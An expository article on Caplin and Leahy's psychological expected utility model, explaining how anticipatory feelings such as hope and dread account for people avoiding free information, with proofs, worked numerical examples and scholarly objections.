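# The psychological expected utility model of information avoidance

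## Why would anyone refuse free and useful information?

The psychological expected utility model is an economic theory of how people make decisions while they wait for an uncertain outcome. Andrew Caplin and John Leahy published it in 2001. Standard theory assumes that people care only about how things turn out. Caplin and Leahy added anticipatory feelings, meaning the hope, dread or anxiety people feel while they wait. Economists have since used the model, often in a simplified version, to explain information avoidance, which means declining free information even when it could improve a decision.

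People often refuse free and useful information. Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017), in *Information Avoidance*, describe investors who stop looking at their portfolios when the stock market is down, and managers who avoid hearing arguments against a decision they have provisionally made. Some people at risk of a serious genetic condition decline a free test for it. Golman and his colleagues count a case as active avoidance only if the person knows that the information exists and would turn it down even if it were free, so a patient who skips an expensive test to save money does not qualify.

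Standard economics has trouble explaining these cases. If information matters only because it leads to better decisions, then useful information is worth something, and useless information is worth nothing because a person can ignore it. Nobody, it seems, should prefer not to have information. The formal version of this argument needs a few ideas from probability and the theory of choice.

### Lotteries and expected utility

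In economics, a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. In expected utility theory, each outcome has a number called its utility. A person values a lottery by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding the results, then chooses the lottery with the highest total.

*Choice and the Relative Pleasure of Consequences* (2000) traces this rule to Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 work. Bernoulli combined the rule with a logarithmic utility for money, in which each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. A person with this utility function prefers $10 for sure to a 10 percent chance of $100, although both are worth $10 on average.

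The preference comes from the shape of the utility function. A function is concave if a straight line drawn between any two points on its graph never rises above the graph. It is convex if such a line never falls below the graph. A straight-line function is both. In symbols, f is convex if, for any x and y and any weight t between 0 and 1,

f(t·x + (1 − t)·y) ≤ t·f(x) + (1 − t)·f(y),

and concave if the inequality runs the other way.

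Jensen's inequality extends this from two points to any lottery over numbers. For a convex function, the average of the function's values is at least as large as the function's value at the average, and for a concave function it is at most as large. The square root, for example, is concave. In the gamble above, the square root of the average, $10, is about 3.16, while the average of the square roots is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. Squaring is convex, so the order reverses, with the square of the average at 100 and the average of the squares at 1,000.

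### Beliefs before and after the news

A prior is the probability a person assigns to a hypothesis before receiving information, and a posterior is the probability they assign afterwards. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a hypothesis given a message is the probability that the hypothesis is true and the message arrives, divided by the total probability of that message.

Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, illustrates Bayes' rule with a medical test. One person in a hundred has a certain condition. The test comes out positive for 95 percent of people who have it and 5 percent of people who do not. Most people who test positive do not have the condition, because people without it are far more common. The probability of a positive result is 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.059, so the probability that someone who tests positive has the condition is 0.0095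 / 0.059, or about 16 percent. After a negative result, the probability of having the condition falls from 1 percent to about 0.05 percent.

The test raises a person's belief from 1 percent to 16 percent about 6 percent of the time, and otherwise lowers it to almost nothing. The average of the two posteriors, weighted by how often they occur, equals the prior: 0.059 × 0.161 + 0.941 × 0.0005 = 0.01, apart from rounding.

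This holds for every test and every prior. The probability of a message multiplied by the posterior after that message is the probability that the message arrives and the hypothesis is true. Adding this up over all possible messages gives the probability that the hypothesis is true, which is the prior. Liang gives the intuition that a person who expected to become more optimistic after hearing the news would have reason to be more optimistic already. Nobody who updates by Bayes' rule can therefore expect a test to bring bad news on balance, so if people fear a test, some other feature of it must be the reason.

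### Why free information cannot hurt

Suppose a person must choose one action from a fixed list and is unsure which of two states is true. Let q be the probability the person assigns to the first state, and let U(a, q) be the expected utility of action a at belief q. Since U(a, q) is a probability-weighted average of the action's utilities in the two states, its graph against q is a straight line. Let V(q) be the expected utility of the best action at belief q, which is the height of the highest of these lines at q.

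V is convex. To see why, take any two beliefs q₁ and q₂ and a belief q between them, so that q = t·q₁ + (1 − t)·q₂. Let a* be the best action at q. Then

V(q) = U(a*, q) = t·U(a*, q₁) + (1 − t)·U(a*, q₂) ≤ t·V(q₁) + (1 − t)·V(q₂).

The last step holds because V always reflects the best action, which may not be a* at q₁ or at q₂. A person who learns more can adapt the action to the news instead of having to use the same action in every case.

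Information replaces the prior with one of several posteriors, which average to the prior. The person expects the average of V over the posteriors with the information, and V at the prior without it. By Jensen's inequality, the first is at least as large as the second, so free information cannot make the person worse off in expectation. The same proof works with any number of states.

The difference between the two quantities is the instrumental value of the information, which is what it is worth because it improves a later choice. This value is zero if the action that was best under the prior remains best after every possible message, and positive otherwise. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) states the same condition geometrically. Each prior has a "confidence set" of beliefs around it, and information has positive value exactly when it has some chance of moving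 the person's belief outside that set.

The theorem has several discoverers. Philosophers usually credit I. J. Good, who proved it in 1967 within L. J. Savage's decision theory. Ramsey (1990), in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, had proved decades earlier that free knowledge is beneficial in expectation, but the note remained unpublished for most of the century. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to a 1931 article by Hosiasson as another forerunner. Economists tend to start from David Blackwell's papers of 1951 and 1953, which compare sources of information. *Making Information More Valuable* (2022) traces the economic literature to them.

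The proof assumes that the information is true and is free in every sense, including effort and time. It also assumes that acquiring the information doesn't change the facts that determine whether an action succeeds, and that no one else reacts to what the person knows. A witness who has seen a robber's face is in more danger than one who looked away, because the robber will act on what the witness saw. Standard theory has always accepted this strategic avoidance, and Golman and colleagues treat it separately from avoidance for emotional reasons.

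The proof also assumes that a belief matters only as a set of weights on outcomes, so holding the belief is neither pleasant nor painful. If someone lies awake worrying about a 16 percent chance of illness, U(a, q) includes no loss from that worry.

### A patient who should take the test

In *Information Greenhouse*, Chen (2024) analyses the case of a patient who notices suspicious symptoms. A free test would reveal with certainty whether he is sick. Treatment helps only a sick patient, it costs money or causes pain, and no doctor will give it without a test.

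In a numerical example, the patient is healthy with probability 0.5. His continuation utility, v, is the expected utility of the final outcome, given his current beliefs and the best choice he can make later. If he is healthy, v is 1. If he is sick and goes untreated, v is 0.2. If he is sick and accepts treatment, v is 0.3. Treatment might, for instance, raise his chance of recovery from 0.2 to 0.5 but lower his utility by 0.2.

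Without the test he cannot have treatment, so he expects

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60.

With the test he learns which case is his, and accepts treatment if he is sick. Beforehand, he expects

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65.

An expected-utility maximiser takes the test. Its instrumental value is 0.05, and he would give up anything less than that to have it.

To see whether the test is valuable only because doctors insist on it, suppose he could have the treatment without being tested, and that a healthy person would lose 0.2 from the treatment and gain nothing. His options at three different beliefs would then be as follows.

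| Probability that he is healthy | No treatment | Treatment | Best choice, V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

At his prior of 0.5 he would decline treatment, so the doctors' rule does not make him worse off. The test moves his belief to 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the average of V at those two points is 0.65. The gain of 0.05 comes from the convexity of V, as in the proof. If treatment did not help a sick patient, the gain would be zero and he would be indifferent to the test. No choice of numbers makes the gain negative, but the same patient may refuse the test if a concave function transforms his expected utility.

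### Music or a warning

People in experiments do not behave like this patient. Caplin and Leahy cite a 1972 laboratory study by James Averill and Miriam Rosenn in which subjects waited for an electric shock without knowing exactly when it would come. They could listen either to music or for a warning signal that preceded the shock. In one condition, subjects who heard the warning could escape the shock, yet 23 percent listened to the music. In another condition, half of the subjects chose to listen for the warning even though they could not escape the shock and the warning had no practical use.

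Both results are hard to reconcile with the theorem, though neither refutes it outright. The warning was not quite free, since subjects who listened for it gave up the music. Someone who loved the music and barely minded the shock could have chosen the music without wanting to avoid information. That explanation is strained for nearly a quarter of the subjects, but the experiment does not rule it out. The other condition is harder to explain with standard theory. A warning that nobody can act on has no instrumental value, so anyone who enjoyed the music even slightly should have chosen it. Those who gave it up behaved as if the information had intrinsic value, meaning value apart from any choice it improves. For the subjects who preferred music to a useful warning, the intrinsic value seems to have been negative.

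In a similar experiment, reported in *Coping with Impending Stress* (1979), people under threat of shock could distract themselves with piped music or monitor cues that predicted the shock. Most preferred to monitor, particularly when they could avoid the shock, and some still preferred it when they could not. Both measured and self-reported arousal were higher during monitoring, especially when the shock was unavoidable. Averill and Rosenn had instead found stronger physiological arousal among the subjects who chose distraction, so the two studies do not settle whether distraction calms people down. In both studies, people differed in what they wanted to know, and the usefulness of the information influenced their choice without fully determining it.

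Payment gives a cleaner test, because a person who pays to stay ignorant cannot merely be saving time or effort. Golman and colleagues describe an experiment by Eil and Rao (2011) in which subjects took an IQ test or had others rate their attractiveness, then received partial feedback that hinted at their final result. Those whose feedback was worse than they expected were less likely to ask for the full result, and some of them paid to avoid it. An expected-utility maximiser who cares only about outcomes would never pay, since looking at the result and ignoring it would be cheaper.

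There is also evidence that some people seek information even when it tells them nothing new. Sicherman and co-workers found that investors were more likely to log in to their accounts several times over a weekend if the stock market had risen. The market was closed, so logins after the first revealed nothing new. Golman and colleagues infer that the investors took pleasure in looking at their gains. Adding a general dislike of information to the standard theory would not explain the behavior of these investors or of half of Averill and Rosenn's subjects.

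### Anticipation in economics before 2001

Loewenstein (1987), in *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption*, found the idea that waiting can itself be pleasant or painful in Jeremy Bentham, who in 1789 counted the pleasures and pains of anticipation among the ingredients of utility. Jevons (1905) called them "anticipal pleasure" and "anticipal pain". In his account, the pleasure of looking forward to a holiday grows with the holiday's length and the enjoyment expected from it, and rises faster and faster as departure approaches. Later economists largely dropped the subject. Their standard model of choice over time assumed that people discount the future, and so want good things early and bad things late.

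Loewenstein asked 30 undergraduates how much they would pay now to get or avoid various outcomes at various delays. On average, they would pay more for a kiss from a film star of their choice in three days than for an immediate one. They would also pay considerably more to avoid an electric shock in one or ten years than to avoid an immediate one. The answers were hypothetical and the group was small, but he found a similar pattern in another survey, where he asked students for the lowest immediate payment they would accept to clean a hundred hamster cages. On average, they wanted $30 if the job was in the coming week and $37 if it was a year away. Students who simply discounted future unpleasantness would have asked for less when the job was a year away.

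His explanation was that people savour good things in advance and dread bad ones. Suppose that an experience begins at time T, lasts for a period L and yields utility U(x) throughout. At an earlier time t, the person already derives from it an anticipatory utility of

(α/δ) · U(x) · (1 − e^(−δL)) · e^(−δ(T − t)).

Here α measures how vividly the person can imagine the experience, and δ measures how quickly anticipation fades as the experience lies further off. The formula reproduces Jevons's holiday: anticipation grows with L and with U(x), and accelerates as t approaches T. The person adds up the utility from anticipation and from the experience itself, discounting both at an ordinary rate r. Postponing a pleasure then pays if

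(α/δ) · (1 − e^(−δL)) > 1 − e^(−rL).

The left side is the gain from savouring, and the right side is the loss from waiting. For a very short experience, the condition reduces to α > r, which is why a vivid and fleeting pleasure such as the kiss is worth putting off. The same reasoning gives people a motive to get an unpleasant experience over with.

Loewenstein's model explains why people might choose when to have an experience, but not why they would refuse to hear about one. He built it for a single act of consumption "under conditions of certainty", so the person in it already knows what is coming and when. Chen names a 1999 paper by George Wu, along with Caplin and Leahy's, among those that extended anticipation to risk. News can change a person's feelings only when there is risk, because someone who still considers several futures possible can hope for a good one and may lose that hope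 by finding out.

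## How do anticipatory feelings enter utility in Caplin and Leahy's model?

Expected utility theory needs a list of a lottery's possible outcomes, which economists call prizes. These are usually sums of money or states of health. Caplin and Leahy kept the theory but made the prizes states of mind. In their model, physical events matter to a person only through the states of mind they produce. Caplin (2011), in *From Psychological to Perceptual Expected Utility Theory*, names anxiety, dread, curiosity and the love of suspense among the feelings economists can include this way.

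### Two dates and two states of mind

The person waits at date 1, and the outcome arrives at date 2. Let s₁ and s₂ be what physically happens at the two dates, and m₁ and m₂ the person's states of mind. For a patient with suspicious symptoms, s₁ may be an ordinary month at work and s₂ either health or illness. Each state of mind is a list of numbers, such as the intensities of fear and hope, which a researcher could in principle measure.

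The state m₁ depends on what happens at date 1 and on what the person expects to happen at date 2. The state m₂ depends only on what happens at date 2, because the model ends there. Anticipatory feelings therefore arise only at date 1. For example, the pleasure a recovered patient takes in his health at date 2 is a feeling about the present.

Pope and Selten (2010), in *Risk in a simple temporal framework for expected utility theory*, restate the model for a finite number of outcomes and treat m₂ as another name for s₂. This version cannot represent disappointment or relief. Two patients who recover have the same m₂, even if one expected to recover and the other had given up hope. In the framework Pope and Selten prefer, the Stages of Knowledge Ahead Theory, a good outcome can bring more joy the less probable it was.

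### From a temporal lottery to a state of mind

A temporal lottery, which David Kreps and Evan Porteus introduced in 1978, is a lottery that also specifies the dates when its uncertainty ends. Pope and Selten show why the dates matter with a two-dollar ticket that has a one-in-a-million chance of winning a million dollars. The buyer may be paying mainly for the hope of winning, so a later draw can make the ticket more attractive even though the prizes and odds stay the same.

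Caplin and Leahy's model therefore needs a rule that turns a temporal lottery into a state of mind. Call this rule M, and let p be the probabilities of the date-2 outcomes, given everything the person has learned by date 1. Then

m₁ = M(s₁, p).

Caplin calls the rule, M, a "production function" for inner states. It specifies what a person feels in a given situation, but not how much the person likes or dislikes the feeling. The axioms do not supply M, so anyone who applies the model has to propose a version of it, ideally based on psychological evidence.

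News affects feelings by changing p. Suppose that a patient is healthy with probability 0.5 and that a test at date 1 would show whether he is. Without the test, he is certain to spend date 1 in the state of mind of someone with even odds. With the test, he is equally likely to have the state of mind of someone who knows he is well or of someone who knows he is ill. M thus turns a choice about information into a choice between two lotteries over pairs (m₁, m₂).

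### The axioms and the additive utility

Caplin and Leahy assume that the person's ranking of lotteries over such pairs is complete and transitive, so that the person can compare any two lotteries and the preferences never form a cycle. The ranking must also be continuous, which means that a very small change in probabilities cannot reverse a strict preference. Finally, it must satisfy the substitution axiom, which many economists call independence. If the person prefers lottery f to lottery g, then for any third lottery k and any probability β above zero, the person also prefers "f with probability β, otherwise k" to "g with probability β, otherwise k".

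These conditions give expected utility in its usual form, in which the person ranks lotteries by the average value of a function u(m₁, m₂). A further axiom, which Caplin and Leahy took from the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, splits u into a part for each date. Under this axiom, the person is indifferent between two lotteries if they give the same probabilities for m₁ and for m₂, each considered alone, regardless of how the two states of mind are paired.

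Pope and Selten give a short proof that this makes utility additive. Fix a reference pair (m₁⁰, m₂⁰) and take any other pair (m₁, m₂). Compare these two lotteries:

- (m₁, m₂⁰) or (m₁⁰, m₂), each with probability ½
- (m₁⁰, m₂⁰) or (m₁, m₂), each with probability ½

Both give even odds of m₁ and m₁⁰ at the first date, and even odds of m₂ and m₂⁰ at the second. The person must be indifferent between them, so

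u(m₁, m₂⁰) + u(m₁⁰, m₂) = u(m₁⁰, m₂⁰) + u(m₁, m₂).

Now define u₁(m₁) as u(m₁, m₂⁰) − u(m₁⁰, m₂⁰), and u₂(m₂) as u(m₁⁰, m₂). Rearranging gives

u(m₁, m₂) = u₁(m₁) + u₂(m₂).

The person therefore values a temporal lottery at the expected value of u₁(m₁) + u₂(m₂), where M determines m₁. If the patient cannot act on a test result, the test does not change the expected value of u₂, because his posteriors average to his prior. Whether he wants the test then depends only on u₁. The theory can accommodate the subjects in Averill and Rosenn's experiment who listened for a warning they could not use.

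Fishburn himself pointed out that the additivity axiom is open to doubt. Suppose one lottery gives either a calm wait followed by illness or a fearful wait followed by health, with even odds. A second lottery, also with even odds, gives either a calm wait followed by health or a fearful wait followed by illness. The axiom requires indifference between the two, but someone might prefer the first because it guarantees something good at one date or the other.

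Someone else might prefer the second lottery, on the ground that hope is worth more when it comes true. Caplin analyses such preferences with a version of the model that collapses the two dates into one. Let p be the person's belief that the good outcome will occur. Utility is αp + (1 − α) if it does occur and βp if it does not, where α and β are numbers between 0 and 1 that measure the weight of optimism in each case. The average utility of holding belief p is then

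p·[αp + (1 − α)] + (1 − p)·βp = (α − β)p² + (1 − α + β)p.

If α is larger than β, this is a convex function of p. If α equals β, which Caplin considers natural when each date has its own utility, the squared term disappears and the average is p. Under additivity, then, utility can be nonlinear in beliefs only if feelings are nonlinear in beliefs.

### Pope's objection to the substitution axiom

Robin Pope had argued since the 1980s that expected utility theory ignores what people go through before they learn an outcome, and that this makes the substitution axiom unreasonable. Pope and Selten illustrate the objection with a patient who has a rare nerve disease. He has a 45 percent chance of being blind in 50 months, a 45 percent chance of having completely lost his sense of balance by then, and a 10 percent chance of being unharmed. He will learn which after 46 months. A treatment would remove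 the danger to his balance but raise the probability of blindness to 90 percent.

Suppose he would slightly prefer a 90 percent chance of losing his balance to a 90 percent chance of blindness, although neither of his options gives him the first. Going untreated is an even mixture of these two prospects, so by the substitution axiom he should prefer going untreated to the treatment. Yet he might reasonably choose the treatment, because he would then know which disability to expect. He could learn Braille and get used to the idea of being blind, instead of having to prepare for two different disabilities.

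Caplin and Leahy respond by applying the axiom to states of mind rather than health outcomes. In an invented example, u₂ is −10 for blindness, −9 for loss of balance and 0 for no harm, while u₁ is −1 if the patient knows which disability to prepare for and −3 if he does not.

| Prospect | u₁ | Average of u₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% loss of balance (not available) | −1 | −8.10 | −9.10 |
| 90% blindness (treatment) | −1 | −9.00 | −10.00 |
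| 45% each (no treatment) | −3 | −8.55 | −11.55 |

The patient takes the treatment and violates no axiom. An even mixture of the first two prospects, defined over states of mind, would leave him prepared whichever one he got, and would be worth −9.55. Going untreated puts him in a third state of mind that neither of the first two prospects contains. Caplin concludes that the substitution axiom is "as reasonable as ever" once the prizes are subjective, and Pope and Selten concede that their example no longer works against this model.

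One of Pope and Selten's remaining objections concerns the weight β in the axiom. They argue that every probability in the theory has a date at which it resolves, but β has none, so it cannot be a probability. One can answer that chance selects a pair of mental states just as date 1 begins, before the person has time to feel anything about the draw. That answer suits a test whose result comes at once, but if a patient has to wait two anxious weeks for a result, the model needs an extra date for the wait.

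Another complaint is that the person must rank lotteries that could never occur. Caplin's example is a person who believes the odds are even when the good outcome has a 90 percent chance, which nobody can knowingly arrange for themselves. Caplin replies that such a situation may still arise when other people act strategically, and describes the rankings as thought experiments in the spirit of Savage. Savage had answered a similar question from Robert Aumann, about impossible combinations in his own theory, by saying that he would not mind being hanged "so long as it be done without damage to my health or reputation".

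The complaint matters because the proof of additivity depends on combining states of mind in ways that may not be possible in real life. The idea of including emotions in the outcomes goes back to Paul Samuelson and Harry Markowitz in the 1950s. Pope argues in *Reconciliation with the Utility of Chance by Elaborated Outcomes* that doing so makes it impossible to derive expected utility from the usual axioms. This weakens the claim that a rational person must have preferences of Caplin and Leahy's form. It does not show that the form describes behavior wrongly, and Pope and Selten allow that additive utility may fit some people well.

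Economists have had a more practical worry, that feelings are harder to observe than purchases. *Anticipatory Utility*, a short retrospective on the 2001 paper, recalls that many theorists thought it "against the rules" to model a force such as fear, whose effect on choice is indirect. It argues that the same rule would forbid economists to model beliefs, or utility itself. Epstein (2008), in *Living with Risk*, notes that Caplin and Leahy later suggested surveys, physiological measures and brain scans as sources of evidence. He instead builds a theory of anxiety from choices alone. He also drops the substitution axiom, partly because it excludes some plausible patterns in the demand for information.

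### An anxious investor

Caplin and Leahy illustrate the model with an example about asset prices. An investor consumes at both dates, and at date 1 he feels anxious about his consumption at date 2. His anxiety falls with the mean of date-2 consumption and rises with its variance. M thus depends on these two features of the lottery, and u₁ includes a loss from anxiety.

A simple version of the argument runs as follows. Let w be the utility of consumption c₁ at date 1 and u the utility of consumption c₂ at date 2. Let a be the reduction in anxiety from one more unit of mean consumption, and b the increase in anxiety from one more unit of variance. Suppose the investor considers buying a little more of an asset that costs P now and pays an uncertain amount R at date 2. He is content with his holdings when the cost of the last unit equals its benefit:

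P·w′(c₁) = E[u′(c₂)·R] + a·E[R] − 2b·Cov(c₂, R).

Here w′ and u′ are marginal utilities, E is an average over outcomes, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the asset pays well when consumption is already high. The first term on the right is the usual one, and the other two come from anxiety. An asset reduces the investor's anxiety by raising what he expects to have, and increases it if it adds to the variance of his consumption.

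A safe asset has no covariance with consumption, so it only calms the investor, and its price rises. Stocks both calm and worry him, and their price falls if the worry outweighs the comfort. Suppose w′ and u′ both equal 1, so the investor has no ordinary aversion to risk. His date-2 consumption comes entirely from stocks, which pay 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, giving a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25. Without anxiety, a unit of stocks and a safe payment of 1 would both cost 1. With a = 0.02 and b = 0.08, the safe payment costs 1.02 and the stocks cost 1 + 0.02 − 0.04 = 0.98. The stocks now return about 2 percent on average, and the safe asset loses about 2 percent.

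Historical returns show a similar pattern on a larger scale. Stocks have returned much more than safe government debt, and standard theory can explain the gap only by assuming that investors are implausibly averse to risk, a problem economists call the equity premium puzzle. The low return on safe assets is also a puzzle. Anxiety helps with both because it widens the predicted gap and lowers the predicted safe return. But the example only illustrates this mechanism and does not estimate its size. Ten years later, Caplin still listed the link between the equity premium and "living with uncertainty" as a question.

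### Possibility and probability

The lottery's mean and variance may be the wrong inputs to M because, as Caplin and Leahy point out, anxiety may respond more to the possibility of a bad outcome than to its probability. A traveller who is afraid of flying may be no calmer after learning that crashes are ten times rarer than he thought.

The investor's anxiety about a loss falls roughly in proportion to the loss's probability. If he has a 1 in 100 chance of losing 10 units of consumption, the possible loss lowers his mean consumption by 0.1 and adds 0.99 to the variance. At 1 in 10,000, the figures are 0.001 and about 0.01, so his anxiety about the loss falls to around a hundredth of what it was. If he reacted instead to the mere possibility of a loss, his anxiety would fall very little until the probability reached zero and then disappear all at once. Someone like that would pay much more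 to eliminate a last small risk than to reduce a large risk by the same amount.

The general model can accommodate this person, because the continuity axiom restricts how he ranks states of mind, not how M produces them. Pope and Selten would still find his preferences over temporal lotteries odd, because they consider it natural for the date of the news to matter less and less as one outcome becomes almost certain. But for someone kept awake by the mere possibility of disaster, it matters a great deal whether he can rule it out today or only next month.

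### The simplified version

Most later work on information avoidance uses a much simpler model. It replaces the whole description of a person's prospects with one number, the continuation utility v, which here is the expected value of u₂.

Suppose that the feelings at date 1 depend only on v, and write h(v) for the utility they bring. Suppose also that nothing else of interest happens at date 1. Then u₁(m₁) = h(v), the average of u₂ is v, and the person's utility at date 1 is

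v + h(v) = φ(v).

The person values information by averaging φ(v) over the messages he might receive. The emotional term h distinguishes φ from standard theory. If h is zero, φ(v) equals v and the person maximises expected utility in the usual way.

For a fixed action at date 2, v is linear in the person's beliefs. In φ(v) = v + h(v), adding the linear term v doesn't change which way h bends, so φ is concave exactly when h is concave and convex exactly when h is convex (φ″ = h″). A choice between actions makes v convex in beliefs, but that curvature reflects the instrumental value of information rather than feelings.

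The function φ must be increasing, so that the person always prefers better prospects. This allows h to fall as v rises, as long as it falls more slowly than v rises. For example, someone might feel more nervous as a good outcome becomes more likely and still want it to become more likely.

Kőszegi (2003), in *Health anxiety and patient behavior*, was among the first to use this form. His patient's utility at date 1 increases with her expected future health, given the available information. He admits that it might look strange for a patient to care only about her feelings at date 1 and not about her actual health later, but he answers that the same function can include concern for future health without changing behavior. This is the step from h(v) to v + h(v). Chen applies φ to the utility the patient expects at date 2, and assumes that no anticipatory feelings arise within a single date.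 A patient who has accepted treatment therefore feels no suspense while he waits to see whether it works.

Chen also sets φ(1) = 1, a choice of scale that makes h zero for a patient who is certain to be healthy. Doubling φ would leave the patient's decisions at date 1 unchanged, but it would change the difference φ(v) − v. We can therefore infer from those decisions whether h is concave or convex, but not how large it is. Interpreting h as the value of hope requires a further argument.

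The distortion function φ differs from the rule M in the 2001 model, though the two are easy to confuse, especially because Pope and Selten write M as a capital Φ. M maps a lottery and what happens at date 1 to a state of mind, which may have many dimensions and has no utility until u₁ assigns it one. The distortion function maps one number to another and already combines M, u₁ and the utility of the final outcome, so evidence about its shape is not direct evidence about how prospects produce feelings.

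### What the simplified version leaves out

The simplified version can represent fear of bad news but not anxiety about risk itself, because two prospects with the same v must feel the same. A patient who is certain of an outcome worth 0.6 has v = 0.6. So does a patient who has even odds of an outcome worth 1 or 0.2 and won't learn which until date 2. The second patient may be sick with worry while the first is calm, but φ assigns both the same utility.

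Asset prices show how much this matters. If anticipation enters the investor's utility only through φ, his condition for buying an asset becomes

P·w′(c₁) = φ′(v)·E[u′(c₂)·R].

The factor φ′(v) is the same for every asset, so with consumption unchanged, anticipation raises or lowers all prices in the same proportion. The price of stocks relative to safe assets is therefore the one standard theory predicts, and anxiety no longer makes stocks cheap and safe assets expensive.

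The model also cannot represent feelings that depend on attention. Caplin discusses an idea from Kim Witte, a researcher on health communication, that a frightening message can lead people either to protect themselves or to stop listening. In Caplin's version, fear is the size of a health threat multiplied by its probability and by the attention the person gives it. Taking a precaution lowers the probability but draws attention to the danger. If it cuts the probability from 20 to 10 percent, fear still rises if attention more than doubles. The person is then more afraid even though his prospects have improved. Someone else with equally good prospects who had never thought about the threat would feel no fear, so no function of v alone can describe both people.

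Pope and Selten's nerve patient is a harder case for the simplified version than for the general one. His three prospects have continuation utilities of −8.10, −9.00 and −8.55, and all three leave him uncertain until the same date. Since φ is increasing, it must rank them in the order of v, which puts going untreated above the treatment. Caplin and Leahy could answer the objection because their model treats the patient's uncertainty about which disability to expect as a separate state of mind. The simplified version omits that state, so it predicts that he will refuse the treatment however much he hates not knowing.

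## Why does the curvature of the distortion function decide who avoids information?

In the simplified model, a person who can hear some news at date 1 compares φ(E[v]), his utility if he stays ignorant, with E[φ(v)], his average utility if he listens. E is the average over the messages he might receive. He applies φ after averaging if he stays ignorant and before averaging if he listens, and the order matters only if φ is curved.

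### The curvature theorem

Suppose that the person has no decision to make, so news can affect only his feelings. Message i arrives with probability πᵢ and takes his continuation utility to vᵢ. Since v is linear in his beliefs and his posteriors average to his prior, the values vᵢ average to w, his continuation utility without news:

w = π₁v₁ + π₂v₂ + … + πₙvₙ.

If φ is concave, Jensen's inequality gives

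φ(w) ≥ π₁φ(v₁) + π₂φ(v₂) + … + πₙφ(vₙ),

so he is at least as well off without the signal, whatever the signal is. If φ is convex, the inequality runs the other way and he welcomes every signal. If φ is linear, the two sides are equal and he is indifferent. When φ is strictly concave, meaning that its graph has no straight stretches, any news that might change v makes him strictly worse off.

Suppose the patient has even odds of being healthy and no treatment exists. His continuation utility is 1 if he is healthy and 0.2 if he is sick. With the concave function φ(v) = √v, his utility without the test is √0.6 = 0.7746. A good result would raise it to 1, a gain of 0.2254, and a bad one would lower it to √0.2 = 0.4472, a loss of 0.3274. The two results are equally likely and the loss is larger, so he avoids the test. With the convex function φ(v) = v², his utility would be 0.36 without the test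 and 0.52 on average with it, so he would want to know.

The converse also holds. Suppose that a person rejects every signal at every prior. Take any two levels of continuation utility, x and y, and any weight t between 0 and 1. Choose a prior at which v equals t·x + (1 − t)·y, and offer him a signal that takes v to x with probability t and to y with probability 1 − t. Such a signal always exists, because some signal produces any set of posteriors that average to the prior. He rejects it, so

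φ(t·x + (1 − t)·y) ≥ t·φ(x) + (1 − t)·φ(y),

which is the definition of concavity. The same argument with the inequality reversed shows that a person who welcomes every signal has a convex φ. Someone who is indifferent to every signal satisfies both inequalities, so his φ is linear. Chen states the two directions together, saying that a patient avoids information if and only if φ is concave.

Conversely, to infer that φ is concave, we need to see someone refuse many signals at many priors. If they refuse a conclusive test at every prior, we learn only that φ lies on or above the straight line between its endpoints, and it could still be convex in places. If they refuse every signal at a single prior w, we learn only that some straight line touches φ at w and never falls below φ. A study that offers one conclusive test to patients with similar risks therefore cannot establish that φ is concave,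 even if all of them refuse.

### Partial information

The theorem covers imprecise signals as well as conclusive ones, and it ranks some signals against each other. A signal becomes more informative when one of its messages splits in two. Where the person would have held belief r, he now holds either p or q, which average to r. Dillenberger and Raymond (2019), in *Additive-Belief-Based Preferences*, define a preference for early resolution as liking every such split, and a preference for late resolution as disliking every such split. If φ is concave, Jensen's inequality applies to each split separately, so the person prefers the less informative signal whenever one signal refines another.

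For the untreatable patient, a rough test might move the probability of health to 0.25 or 0.75. His continuation utility v would then be 0.4 or 0.8, and the average of √v would be 0.7634. This is lower than the 0.7746 he has without a test but higher than the 0.7236 he expects from a conclusive one.

Dillenberger and Raymond prove their result for feelings that may depend on the whole list of probabilities, as feelings do in the 2001 model. In that model, a person without a decision to make prefers late resolution exactly when u₁(M(s₁, p)) is concave in the probabilities p, and early resolution exactly when it is convex. The anxious investor is an example of the convex case. His anxiety rises with variance, which is concave in the probabilities, so news lowers his anxiety on average. In the earlier example, learning his return at date 1 would cut the variance from 0.25 to zero and reduce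 his anxiety by 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.02. Worry about risk itself therefore has the opposite effect to a concave φ, which makes a person avoid news.

The model cannot describe an investor who is equally happy to learn his return today or at the end of the year, but dislikes learning it bit by bit. If he is indifferent between learning everything at date 1 and everything at date 2, whatever his prior, then φ must lie on the straight line between its endpoints. Because φ is linear, he is indifferent to partial news too. Dillenberger and Raymond show that no model in which utility depends only on the level of beliefs can produce a strict dislike of gradual news. A model that explains the investor's preference would have to make his utility depend on changes in his beliefs, as it would if each fall in his expectations hurt more than an equal rise pleased him.

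### Risk that resolves now and risk that resolves later

The theorem has an older interpretation that does not involve feelings. Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, gave axioms for preferences over temporal lotteries. When the person has no decision to make, the simplified model is a special case of their model. The person takes the expected utility of the risk that remains after date 1, applies φ, and then averages over the news that may come at date 1.

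Suppose a ticket pays $100 or nothing with even odds. The draw can take place at date 1 or date 2, but the money always arrives at date 2, and learning the result early changes none of the owner's plans. Let his utility for money be u(x) = x and let φ(v) = √v. With a late draw, his expected utility v is 50 throughout date 1, so the ticket is worth as much to him as a sure $50. With an early draw, v becomes either 100 or 0 at date 1. The average of √100 and √0 is 5, which equals √25, so the ticket is worth only $25 to him. The concavity of φ makes him averse to risk that resolves at date 1, although he is neutral towards the same risk when it resolves at date 2.

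The person evaluates late risks with u(x) and early risks with φ(u(x)). Applying a concave transformation to a utility function makes a person more risk-averse, so someone with a concave φ is more averse to early risk than to late risk. The reverse is true if φ is convex. Chen describes the same comparison for a patient who will end up healthy with probability η. Late resolution gives him φ(η), and early resolution gives him η·φ(1), if φ(0) = 0.

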